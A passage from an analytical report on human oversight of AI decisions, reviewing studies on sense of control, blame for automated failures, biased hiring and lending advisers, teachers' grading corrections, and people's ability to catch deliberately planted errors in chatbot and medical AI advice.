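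On both measures, the sense of control weakened at each step up in automation. At the first three levels the person pressed the same button to start the turn, but she felt less responsible for it if the autopilot had chosen the heading. Similarly, a doctor who signs a plan that DocBot wrote puts it into effect, but she may not feel that the treatment was her decision.

Thirteen people is a small sample, although each tried all four levels and the differences were large. The indirect measure showed no significant effect of automation when the real delay was only three quarters of a second. Full automation is also harder to compare with the other levels on this measure, because people didn't press anything and instead timed the gap from a light and a sound.

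In the aircraft, people who had less to do also felt less in control. Designers can also change how much control people feel without changing how much they have. In a simulation of autonomous driving, Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sense of Agency in Human*, found that people's sense of control, measured indirectly, was highest when the system explained both its immediate and its longer-term intentions. Such an explanation may be useful to a driver, but it doesn't give her any new way to steer the car.

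Actual control can also make an AI seem better at its job. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had people play a video game in which they and an AI cooked and delivered soup together. Participants who could tell the AI which tasks to favour rated it as more effective and more enjoyable to play with. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that in low-stakes settings, the reason to include a person may be to satisfy people's preferences, even if an AI would score higher alone. That reason is good enough for a cooking game, but in a hospital where an AI would do better alone, patients would get worse care because of a doctor's preference.

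### Does feeling in control lead to better interventions?

People who have been watching an automatic system may struggle to understand the situation and take over when it fails. According to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, researchers have proposed that losing the sense of control is one cause. This theory is plausible, and if it is right, designs that restore the sense of control should also help people respond to failures. Berberian and colleagues left this question to future research.

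In driver studies described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, drivers' sense of control had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over a self-driving car if something went wrong. The more drivers trusted the system, the less likely they were to keep track of their surroundings, which they would need to do to take over safely. Respondents generally said that they accepted responsibility when operating such a car.

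A non-significant result does not prove that there is no effect, and intending to grab the wheel is different from grabbing it in time. Even so, the finding is a reason not to treat drivers' sense of control as a substitute for testing what they do. Tkiouat's doctoral thesis, *The Attentional Cost of IT Interference and Delegation* (2024), which includes research on automated driving, puts more emphasis on whether people expect to have to act. A driver who expects to be needed in the next minute has a reason to watch the road, whether or not she feels she is driving.

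The Zurich experiment gives some indirect evidence about the sense of control, because it measured confidence as well as accuracy. People who could adjust the forecasts rated their confidence in the ones they submitted at 48 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 41 for those who could not, but their forecasts were slightly less accurate. Confidence is not the same as a sense of control, but a hospital that asked its doctors how well oversight was working would hear about their confidence.

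So these studies give no good evidence that people who feel more in control intervene better. A proper test would give every overseer the same powers, plant some errors, and randomly vary how much control overseers feel, perhaps by changing what the system explains. If the group that felt more in control corrected more errors without wrongly changing more correct outputs, it would be worth encouraging that feeling for safety.

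### Why a human reassures onlookers

Patients, applicants and defendants do not operate the system, but their trust affects whether organisations use it. Studies find that a human's presence reassures both people affected by AI decisions and members of the public who imagine AI being used in high-stakes settings. Langer, Baum and Laux suggest several reasons for this in the In-Mind article on DocBot. People may expect a doctor to catch DocBot's mistakes, consider their circumstances, show empathy, explain the diagnosis and be easier to persuade than a machine. They may also want someone to answer for a mistake. A human can also make an unfamiliar process feel familiar, much as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays by phone.

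Langer, Baum and Laux point out that each of these expectations may be false. Accuracy aside, the doctor may understand DocBot's diagnoses no better than the patient does, and she may lack the authority to change them. The patient's trust would then be unwarranted and could help the system spread even though the doctor had improved nothing.

Patients may still be right to trust a doctor to listen to them and answer for the result, even if she cannot make their treatment safer. A hospital could avoid misleading patients by telling them which of these things the doctor does.

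Support for human monitoring does not seem to depend on evidence that it improves accuracy. Sele and Chugunova asked participants how often a human should stay involved when algorithms make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average answer was 75, and more than 30% chose 100. The participants were mostly students of technical subjects and were generally positive about algorithms. The researchers suggest that participants either did not realise that human adjustments reduced accuracy or were willing to accept the loss. If they did not realise it, telling people how well overseers perform might change their minds.

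### Who gets the blame

Many people want to be able to take over from a machine even if it does better without them. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people preferred a car with a manual mode even if the mode cost extra and the car drove better by itself. In their first experiment, described by Dinerstein (2024) in *The Illusion of Control*, 97 Americans chose between two self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10% more.

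In another experiment, 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car in the year 2035 that swerved into traffic and severely injured two people. Half read that the car had no manual mode, and half that it had one but the owner had let the car drive itself. The second group condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable for the damage, though still more liable than the owner. The researchers found a similar shift with stories about a surgical robot that cut an artery, an AI that missed a tumour on an X-ray, and a stock-picking program that lost a widow's savings.

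Another experiment, with 454 Americans, examined why this happens. When the car had a manual mode, participants saw the human as more of a cause of the accident and thought more about what that person could have done differently. Both were associated with greater blame. People blamed the human even when they knew that the AI was less likely to err than a person. Arnestad and colleagues stress that observers hold the person more responsible even if that person had neither the time nor the ability to take over.

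When people assign blame, they seem to consider what someone could have prevented. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, found that blame for an AI's wrong decision depended on how far people thought each party had a duty to prevent it and was capable of doing so. A manual mode makes the owner look capable of intervening, even if there was too little time. An onlooker who hears that the car had a steering wheel may not ask whether the owner had ten seconds or half a second to use it.

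Research on shared driving has had similar results. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described cases in which a car with a human and a machine driver killed a pedestrian. When only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, but when both had, they blamed the human more than the machine. Young (2022), in *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?*, reports on an online study in which people put most of the blame on the drivers of partially automated cars for crashes that the researchers thought the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

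This is what we would expect from Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, in which blaming the human shields the makers of the technology. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Researchers who study the sense of control cite the same accidents as cases in which operators may have been unable to take over when automated equipment failed. If both interpretations are right, people took the blame for failing to do something that the system's design had made very difficult.

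The manual-mode experiments support a weaker version of the idea, since participants still assigned most of the liability to the manufacturer. These participants had only read a short story, and their opinions may differ from the verdict of a court that has heard evidence about reaction times.

Shifting blame can affect safety, though these experiments did not test how. A doctor may override DocBot more often if she fears blame for missing errors, and less often if she fears blame for departing from its advice. Neither fear, nor a stern instruction to be vigilant, makes her better at telling good plans from bad ones.

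In the worst arrangement, the human takes the blame without having had a real chance to act. *Humans in the Loop* gives the example of a car that signals its driver to take over moments before a crash. To avoid blaming the driver unfairly, an investigator could establish how much warning she had and whether an attentive person could have acted on it in time. If not, the manual mode should not count as a safeguard or as a reason to blame her.

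### When safer decisions add up to more harm

Since the presence of a human can make an AI system more widely used, it can increase total harm even if it makes each decision safer. Suppose DocBot writes 1,000 plans a month without review, and each causes one unit of harm on average. The hospital then appoints a doctor whose review cuts the harm per plan by 10%. Patients and staff find this reassuring, so the hospital uses DocBot for 25% more patients. The harm from DocBot's plans becomes

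1,250 × 0.9 = 1,125 units

which is 12.5% more than before. In general, if use grows by a fraction g and harm per decision falls by a fraction r, the harm from AI decisions rises when

(1 + g)(1 − r) > 1, or g > r/(1 − r)

An increase in use of about 11% is enough to cancel a 10% reduction in harm per decision. If the doctor halved the harm per decision, use would have to double to cancel the benefit.

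This calculation leaves out what would have happened to the 250 extra patients. Suppose doctors working without DocBot would have treated them and caused k units of harm per patient. Total harm without the overseer would then be 1,000 + 250k, and with her it is 1,125. Appointing her reduces total harm if

1,000 + 250k > 1,125, or k > 0.5

So total harm falls if the doctors caused more than half as much harm per patient as unreviewed DocBot. It can fall even if they were somewhat safer than DocBot, because the overseer also makes the original 1,000 plans safer. The table shows how the threshold of one half changes with the quality of her review, if use always grows by 25%.

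| Effect of review on harm per plan | Harm from DocBot's plans | Total harm falls if each replaced decision caused more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less | 1,000 | 0 units |
| 10% less | 1,125 | 0.5 |
| 5% less | 1,187.5 | 0.75 |
| No change | 1,250 | 1 |
| 3% more | 1,287.5 | 1.15 |

The last row matches the size of the loss in the Zurich experiment, though that experiment measured forecasting error, not harm. An overseer who makes DocBot slightly worse could still reduce total harm if her presence persuaded the hospital to use DocBot in place of much more harmful decisions. But the hospital might use DocBot where nobody had made a decision before, for example to screen healthy people for rare diseases. The benefits of these extra decisions would have to justify any harm they added.

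The second study by Dietvorst and colleagues is evidence that wider use of a better system can help, and the last ten forecasts in their third study suggest how. In those forecasts, people who relied on their own judgement were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles, while those who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2. The average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 20.3 for those who could adjust them freely.

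Combining these figures with the uptake in the second study gives a rough estimate of the average error. If nobody can adjust the model and 47% use it, the average error is 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5, or about 21.5 percentiles. If people can adjust it by up to 10 percentiles and 71% use it, the error falls to about 19.8. If they can adjust it freely and 71% use it, the error is about 21.5 again, because the adjustments cancel the gain from wider use. Requiring everyone to use the model unchanged would lower the error to 18.2. The estimate is rough because people in the third study chose their method, and those who chose to trust their own judgement may have differed from the rest.

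An employer who can require staff to use a good system may therefore get more accurate results by allowing no adjustments. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that this could make employees dissatisfied or lead them to push for a change, and recommend limited adjustments as a compromise. That makes sense for forecasting exam results, where large adjustments usually do more harm than good. In medicine, a limit that keeps doctors from making good treatment plans worse would be dangerous, because it would also keep them from correcting a tenfold overdose. A hospital could limit routine changes and still let doctors stop a plan, but it would need to test whether they stopped the right ones.

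The argument for wider use also depends on the system being better than what it replaces. Dietvorst's participants knew the model's average error, but a patient who sees a doctor's signature usually doesn't know how often DocBot is wrong or by how much. The signature would be just as reassuring if DocBot were worse than the doctors it replaces, and then each additional patient who trusted it might be worse off.

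The 25% increase in use is an assumption. The experiments measured whether individuals would rely on an algorithm to earn a small bonus, and those choices may be a poor guide to what hospitals buy. To estimate the real effect, an inspector would need to know how many patients DocBot treated before and after the hospital appointed an overseer, and how the additional patients would otherwise have fared. If she checked only the error rate, she would find that DocBot's plans had become 10% safer but miss the 250 extra patients.

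## Do professionals correct unfair advice? Hiring, lending and grading

An overseer can reduce the number of errors and still spread them unfairly. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to 10% of creditworthy men and 10% of creditworthy women. An employee reviews the refusals and reverses 60% of the wrong ones for men but only 40% for women. The bank now wrongly refuses 4% of creditworthy men and 6% of creditworthy women, so the employee has helped both groups but created a gap between them.

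If lending software wrongly refuses a share e of a group and an employee corrects a share c of those errors, a share e(1 − c) of the group is still wrongly refused. An employee who corrects the same share of errors for two groups therefore shrinks any gap between their wrongful refusal rates. For example, if the software wrongly refused 10% of the women and 5% of the men, and the employee caught half the errors in each group, the gap would fall from 5 percentage points to 2.5. So to find out whether oversight reduces discrimination, researchers need to know how often people correct the errors affecting each group.

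### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and decided how much of a 100-point loan, worth €4.30, to repay after it had grown to 300 points.

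The professionals then chose between pairs of these applicants. Recruiters earned four points for every sum their hire had got right, minus a 100-point wage, and bankers earned whatever the borrower repaid. They saw each applicant's gender, nationality, age group, education and income, and an "interview score" based on a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. Each professional made 12 choices, mostly between applicants who differed in gender or nationality.

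The researchers trained two kinds of AI adviser on the applicants' results. The "generic" adviser used all six facts and gave much better grades to men and somewhat better grades to Germans. The "fair" adviser left out gender and nationality, because the researchers had first tried to correct the training data for both biases at once and this had not worked well enough. An adviser that ignores gender is not necessarily fair to women. If women earn less on average and the adviser marks applicants down for low incomes, women will still tend to get lower grades.

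The experimenters gave 477 professionals the generic adviser, 474 the fair one and 460 no adviser. The first two groups saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic that counted. People with the generic adviser could therefore see when an applicant had lost marks for being a woman. The experimenters had also told them that relying on this adviser might lead them to discriminate, and had told people with the fair adviser that it would prevent discrimination.

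To measure discrimination, the researchers estimated how gender and nationality affected an applicant's chance of selection, holding age, education, income and interview score constant. This method detects a recruiter who prefers men to equally qualified women, but not one who turns down many women because of their lower incomes, even if income has nothing to do with the ability to add up numbers.

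### How much the advice mattered

The professionals made little use of either adviser. Even when the adviser rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The result would be the same if a tenth of them always followed the advice and the rest chose at random. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, because good interview scores helped applicants with both the professionals and the software, but the advice still had a detectable effect once the researchers controlled for the applicants' characteristics.

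The researchers expected people to follow the fair adviser more often than the generic one, but found no difference. This is the study's central finding, though people gave the advice so little attention that the study had little chance of detecting a difference.

| | No adviser | Fair adviser | Generic adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the borrowers whom bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
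| Points repaid if bankers had followed the advice | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums by the people whom recruiters hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums if recruiters had followed the advice | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The average applicant repaid 108 points and got 61 sums right, so the professionals did about as well as random choice would have. Following the generic adviser would have earned a recruiter about 84 cents more, and following the fair one about 22 cents more. These estimates may be too high, because the researchers tested the advisers only on the 528 applicants used to train them.

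Without an adviser, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The preference for women came from the recruiters, since the bankers did not discriminate significantly by gender. With the fair adviser, the preference for women disappeared but the one for Germans remained.

The generic adviser moved choices towards men and Germans. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that this led to discrimination against women. The detailed results in the later report show less bias against men overall, and bias against women only among male professionals. The direction of the change is the same in both accounts, and its size was probably no more than a few percentage points, since even the strongest recommendations barely affected what people chose.

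The researchers conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by the generic adviser, and people who used it did choose more men and fewer Italians than people who had no adviser. But oversight should be judged against the adviser acting alone, and by that standard the professionals probably reduced discrimination a great deal. Suppose the adviser, acting alone, would hire the man in 80% of the pairs with one man and one woman. If a tenth of the overseers followed its advice and the rest chose at random, they would hire the man in 53% of those pairs. They would have removed most of the bias by ignoring most of the advice, including the useful part, and choosing at random for every job would have removed all of the bias.

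### Did the professionals notice the bias?

The researchers had told the professionals that the generic adviser was biased, yet the professionals rated the two advisers as almost equally fair. The fair adviser scored higher by about a sixth of a standard deviation among recruiters and by less among bankers. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The recruiters may have forgotten the warning after reading it, or they may have seen nothing wrong with what the adviser did. Before making any choices, they rated how important each characteristic was, and only 17% rated gender irrelevant and only 10% rated nationality irrelevant. A recruiter who thinks gender helps predict how well someone adds numbers may not object to software that uses it. Recruiters also had a financial reason to prefer the generic adviser, since following it would have earned them more, but they received no feedback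 that would have shown them this.

One question on the European Commission's page about the project is whether people who use AI to discriminate do so deliberately or by mistake. The ratings can't settle this, because people who said they had relied on the adviser were no more likely to follow it than people who said they had not, which makes their answers weak evidence of how they decided. In the experiment, an explicit warning about bias did not make people follow the generic adviser any less than the fair one. This is discouraging for rules such as Article 14, which depend partly on overseers understanding a system's limitations.

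### Did their overrides add bias?

German professionals favoured German applicants both without an adviser and with the fair adviser, which gave no weight to nationality. An employer who let the fair adviser decide would have avoided this direct preference.

Professionals who said they preferred a certain gender or nationality chose more applicants of that kind. Accurate advice could even strengthen the effect of such preferences. Suppose a recruiter will hire a woman over a man only if she seems at least two points better, and her true quality is 7 while his is 6. With perfect advice, the recruiter knows she is only one point better and always hires the man. Without advice, the recruiter sometimes mistakenly guesses that she is three points better and hires her.

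Gaudeul and colleagues looked for this effect and found no sign of it, since stated preferences influenced choices about equally in all three groups. But the test was weak, because people who mostly ignore an adviser cannot use it to discriminate more precisely. The effect might still appear in a bank whose staff rely heavily on its software.

The conference paper also concludes that people followed the generic adviser more often when it shared their preferences. The gender results fit this conclusion, because male professionals moved further towards men than female professionals did. For nationality, the later report contradicts itself. One passage reports that the generic adviser had more effect on Italians, who had shown no bias against Italian applicants without it, but another reports more effect on Germans. If the first passage is right, the adviser gave some people a bias they did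 not have before, so they were not just selecting advice that suited them.

Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest why some overseers might let a biased recommendation stand. They distinguished their own biases from those of their company and of society, but saw their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. So an overseer who can reject a recommendation and sees that it is unfair may still approve it because she thinks her company wants that applicant. She lacks what Sterz and her co-authors call fitting intentions, so giving her more information would not help.

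However, the 13 had volunteered, and nobody in the experiment worked for a company whose interests could conflict with fairness. Company loyalty could plausibly lead overseers to accept discrimination, but this idea comes from what the 13 said about their jobs. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Both requests are reasonable, since the experiment paid them for results they did not see while choosing.

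Ben Green and Yiling Chen had already found, in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), that people can respond to the same kind of advice differently depending on whom it concerns. They recruited members of the public online and asked them to predict whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. Only some participants saw a computer's risk score, and they still made worse predictions than the score alone. Seeing the score also tended to raise their estimates of risk more for black defendants and lower them more for white ones.

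A court could therefore find in testing that a risk score treats both groups alike, and still get unequal decisions from the people who use it. The participants were not judges, and nobody went to jail because of their answers, so the effect could be quite different in size in a real court. A later section discusses evidence from actual bail decisions, which is a better guide to the size of the effect.

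### Teachers and an unfair mark

The recruiters and bankers could not tell which applicant was better at adding up. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether professionals would correct an unfair recommendation if they could see exactly what was wrong with it. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's answers to a five-part exercise and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher also saw a list of which answers were correct, so working out the fair mark took only simple arithmetic.

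The student deserved 8 in the harsh version, with four correct answers, and 2 in the lenient version, with one. The researchers also randomly varied whether teachers read that a colleague or an algorithm had proposed the mark. Teachers then gave their own mark.

The researchers report that in the harsh version, the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one, was 22% larger when teachers thought the proposed mark came from an algorithm rather than a colleague. This does not mean that 22% more teachers missed the error. With marks out of ten, the gap averaged 1.38 points when the proposed mark was attributed to a colleague and 1.58 when it was attributed to an algorithm, a difference of 0.2 points, or 14%. After a regression adjusted for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics, the algorithm label increased the gap by 0.3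 points, which is the reported 22%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5 points, or from about 8% to 36% of the colleague's gap.

More strikingly, teachers left much of the error in place under either label. Fully correcting the harsh mark meant adding 3 points. On average, teachers corrected about 54% of that error when they thought a colleague had proposed the mark, and 47% when they thought an algorithm had. In the lenient version they corrected less, about 36% and 40%, and the difference between those two figures could be due to chance. Teachers seem to have treated the proposed mark as a reasonable starting point even with the correct answers in front of them. Some may have compromised out of politeness to a colleague, but that would not explain why they also left so much of the error when they thought the mark came from an algorithm.

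Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when it was labelled as an algorithm's rather than a colleague's, but the reason is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability, which would mean that teachers thought the algorithm was more competent. But they also report that teachers rated algorithms as less able than colleagues in both versions, with a smaller gap in the harsh one. These statements cannot both be right as written. Teachers rated the source on qualities such as ability and responsibility only after marking, so they may have adjusted their ratings to justify their marks.

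The title of Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, therefore overstates the finding. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all, and they tended to consider it ethically unacceptable. They could distrust grading software in general and still defer to it on a particular mark. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were too uncertain to support choosing overseers by age or education.

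The experiment did not compare groups of students, so it does not directly measure discrimination, but it suggests how discrimination could get past a careful teacher. If grading software marked immigrant children too harshly more often than others, and teachers corrected only half of each error, those children would still get lower marks than they deserved. Students who get unfairly low marks have a reason to appeal, so a school could catch some of the remaining errors by making appeals easy.

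### Can the system and the organisation make decisions fairer?

Drawing on the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends relying less on individual overseers and more on fair software, fairness training, clear guidelines and continuous monitoring of decisions. It also recommends giving overseers data on their own performance and possible biases.

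The experiment tested only the first of these measures. Removing gender from the adviser's inputs helped make choices neutral between men and women, but removing nationality did not stop German professionals from favouring Germans. It also lowered the banking adviser's accuracy from 92% to 85% in the researchers' own tests. A bank that cares mainly about repayment would have a reason to keep the biased version, so a regulator cannot count on companies to choose the fair one.

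The experiment did not test training, guidelines or monitoring. The case for them comes from interviews and from workshops with experts and policymakers, who suggested them as remedies. They may well work, but the failure of individual oversight is not evidence that they will.

The case for monitoring is the strongest, because one person usually makes too few decisions to reveal a bias. Suppose a company's recruiters choose the man 53% of the time when a man and a woman are equally qualified. A recruiter who makes 12 such choices has no chance of noticing the bias. The company would need data on about 2,200 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and a large employer could collect that many.

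The company would have to check the final decisions as well as the software. If the employer had tested only the fair adviser, it would have found that the software gave no weight to nationality, but missed that its German recruiters still preferred Germans. To check the decisions, a company needs to record applicants' gender and nationality even if the software never uses them. It must also decide which applicants were equally qualified, which is much harder for a real job than for adding up numbers.

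Walter (2023), like Green, called in a policy brief for tests to decide whether to rely on human oversight. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that this assessment should be continuous. The EDPS considers promoting fairness part of what makes oversight effective, so the assessment should count errors and compare them across groups.

### What human review can still add

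There is still a good case for keeping human review, because none of the experiments gave people the information that makes it most useful. The recruiters, like the forecasters in Zurich, had only the facts that the software used, and could not phone applicants or read their references. When interviewed, the recruiters said they added value by judging a candidate's particular situation and qualities that are hard to put into numbers. They may be overconfident, but the experiment cannot show that they are wrong, because it gave them no such information.

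Some of the Greek teachers made the same point about their students. They mentioned illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home, and one asked how to grade a girl whose family would marry her off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. But discretion that lets a teacher help a student in trouble also lets her favour students she likes, and she may sympathise more easily with families like her own.

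Corrêa and colleagues argue that keeping people involved is a political choice, which a society might make for the sake of fairness even if machines could do all the oversight. This is a good reason to give rejected applicants someone who will listen to them, but that person need not approve every recommendation, a task the professionals in these experiments did badly. A bank could let software handle routine applications and have an employee review a refusal when the applicant provides new information or disputes the data. The employee would then have information that the software lacked, though applicants who are reluctant to complain would benefit less.

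The bank could also test whether its employees correct wrongful refusals fairly. It could take loan files that the software has wrongly refused, make two versions of each that differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality, and send the versions to different employees at random. If employees reversed 60% of the refusals for men and 40% for women, the bank would know that its review was creating a gap, even though every reversal corrected a real error.

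## Can people spot wrong AI advice? Chatbot users and physicians

The bank could run that test only because it would know in advance which refusals were wrong. Researchers get the same knowledge by planting errors. They decide which of an AI's answers will be wrong, show people a mix of right and wrong answers, and count how many of each people change. This directly measures the correction rate c and the wrongful override rate w. If a computer randomly picks which answers to falsify for each participant, the same question comes with good advice for some people and bad advice for others, so the bad advice isn't concentrated on the hard questions.

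Real errors are more common with some patients than with others. DocBot would probably be wrong most often about unusual patients, whom the doctor also finds difficult, so she might catch planted errors more often than real ones. That depends largely on how convincing the planted errors are.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave used very tempting errors. In the first of their three experiments, 359 people at a university laboratory attempted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

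Of the 359 participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. People with the chatbot could ask it as much as they liked and enter any answer. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones. They therefore overrode 7.3% of the correct answers and 20.2% of the faulty ones. Each puzzle has only one solution, so every override of a correct answer was a mistake, and w is 7.3%. If every override of a faulty answer was right, c is 20.2%, and people improve on the chatbot only if its error rate is above

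w/(c + w) = 0.073/(0.202 + 0.073), or about 27%

This overstates how well the participants did, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong answer. Across all three experiments, people who had consulted a faulty chatbot accepted its answer 73.2% of the time, gave the right answer 19.7% of the time and gave a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time. So only about three quarters of the overrides were right. If the same was true of the first experiment, c was about 15% and the threshold rises to 33%. This kind of checking would then do harm with any system that was wrong less than a third of the time, and few organisations would buy a less accurate one.

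People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot, including when they chose not to consult it, solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access raised accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first case and lowered it by 14 in the second, so it would help on average unless the chatbot was wrong more than about 64% of the time. If the chatbot were wrong 40% of the time, people with access to it would solve about 55% of the puzzles, more than the 46% they solve alone but less than the 60% the chatbot would get right by itself.

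Shaw and Nave call the adoption of an AI's answer without scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and they count every accepted faulty answer as an instance of it. This overstates the chatbot's effect, because the faulty answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and some participants may have accepted them because they matched their own first guess. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over all puzzles, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of those. Assuming the advice made no difference on the other puzzles, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where people consulted the chatbot. So of every 80 puzzles on which people accepted a faulty answer, they would have got roughly 27 right without the chatbot and most of the others wrong. An overseer who accepts a wrong dose puts the patient at risk in either case, but urging overseers to trust their own judgement won't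 help those who would have made the same error themselves.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. They rated their confidence at 77% on average with the chatbot and 65% without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence in each answer separately, people were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. A hospital that told doctors to seek a second opinion whenever they felt unsure would therefore miss many of the errors caused by the AI. Life's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026), a Hungarian magazine article on AI and medical skills, describes similar results for 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses worse, and their confidence was not a reliable sign of whether they were right.

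### When nobody says "I don't know"

A doctor who doubts a plan but can't say what is wrong with it can hold it back and ask a colleague, instead of signing or changing it. To do this, she must first admit that she does not know. The formula leaves this option out, though it may be her most useful one when a case is beyond her expertise.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether people still say "I don't know" when an AI offers them an answer. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the language model would make something up, and it was wrong almost every time.

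In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask for its advice. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers, all of them wrong. The figures were then 44% and 3%. In the fourth study, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and people declined 35% of the time without it and 1% of the time with it.

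The extra answers were mostly wrong. When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2%. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 30 to 76.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always bad. But participants had no way of knowing that. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has a good reason to answer a question she would otherwise have skipped, and if the AI had usually been right, her score would have gone up. The paper acknowledges that it is still untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually good. However, the drop from 27.5% to 9.2% means that many people also gave up an answer they could have got right for a wrong one from the AI.

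Money at stake made people only a little more cautious. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer only if they were more than 50% sure. In the third study, people under these rules who had no AI were right on 27% of the questions, wrong on 32% and declined the rest, so they lost about half a cent per question. Those who could ask the AI were right on 16%, wrong on 76% and declined only 8%, so they lost about 6 cents per question.

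### Physicians and an AI that got worse

Medicine differs from solving puzzles for a small payment because its overseers have training and care about the result. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a blog post on AI governance, describes a randomised trial published in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

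By the test of effective oversight, the physicians did the most good at the end, when their accuracy was lowest. At the start, the AI alone would have been right 90% of the time, so their review lowered accuracy by about 9 points. They must have spoiled at least 10% of its correct answers, and more if they also corrected some of its errors. Even if they had caught every error, the formula implies that their review could have raised accuracy only if the AI had been wrong more than about 17% of the time. At the end, every answer from the AI was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy was their correction rate. They corrected 58% of its errors, a far higher share than the puzzle solvers did, but leaving the other 42% uncorrected would still be a serious problem in a hospital.

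It is hard to tell how much of that 42% was due to the AI, because in the last stage the researchers deliberately mismatched what physicians heard and what they saw on the screen, which would be confusing even without AI advice. A comparison group that classified the same recordings without AI would show how many of the errors the advice caused.

Few physicians realised that the AI had got worse. Only 6 of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it without prompting, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly. Missing the decline may matter more than any single misdiagnosis, because a physician who notices it can have the system switched off for everyone.

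Physicians can reject bad advice without realising that someone has manipulated it. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* summarises a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians read written cases about critically ill neurological patients with AI advice attached. The physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of decisions where the advice steered them towards one, compared with 2.0% where it did not. Only 2 of the 225 detected the manipulation, so the others who resisted the advice presumably thought that the AI had made an ordinary mistake.

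### Why forming a judgement first did not help

One popular remedy, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to have the overseer reach her own conclusion before she sees the AI's, to keep the AI from misleading her. One group of physicians in the heart-sound trial worked this way, and Neely reports that it did not improve their performance. In the last stage, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial had only 48 physicians, so some of that gap may be chance, but the result doesn't support the remedy.

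Having her own opinion tells the physician whether she disagrees with the AI. It does not tell her which of them is right. Suppose she must choose between two diagnoses and is right 70% of the time by herself, with a probability a = 0.7, and that her errors are independent of the AI's. They disagree if she is right and the AI wrong, or the other way round, so the chance that she is the one who is right when they disagree is

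a·e / [a·e + (1 − a)(1 − e)]

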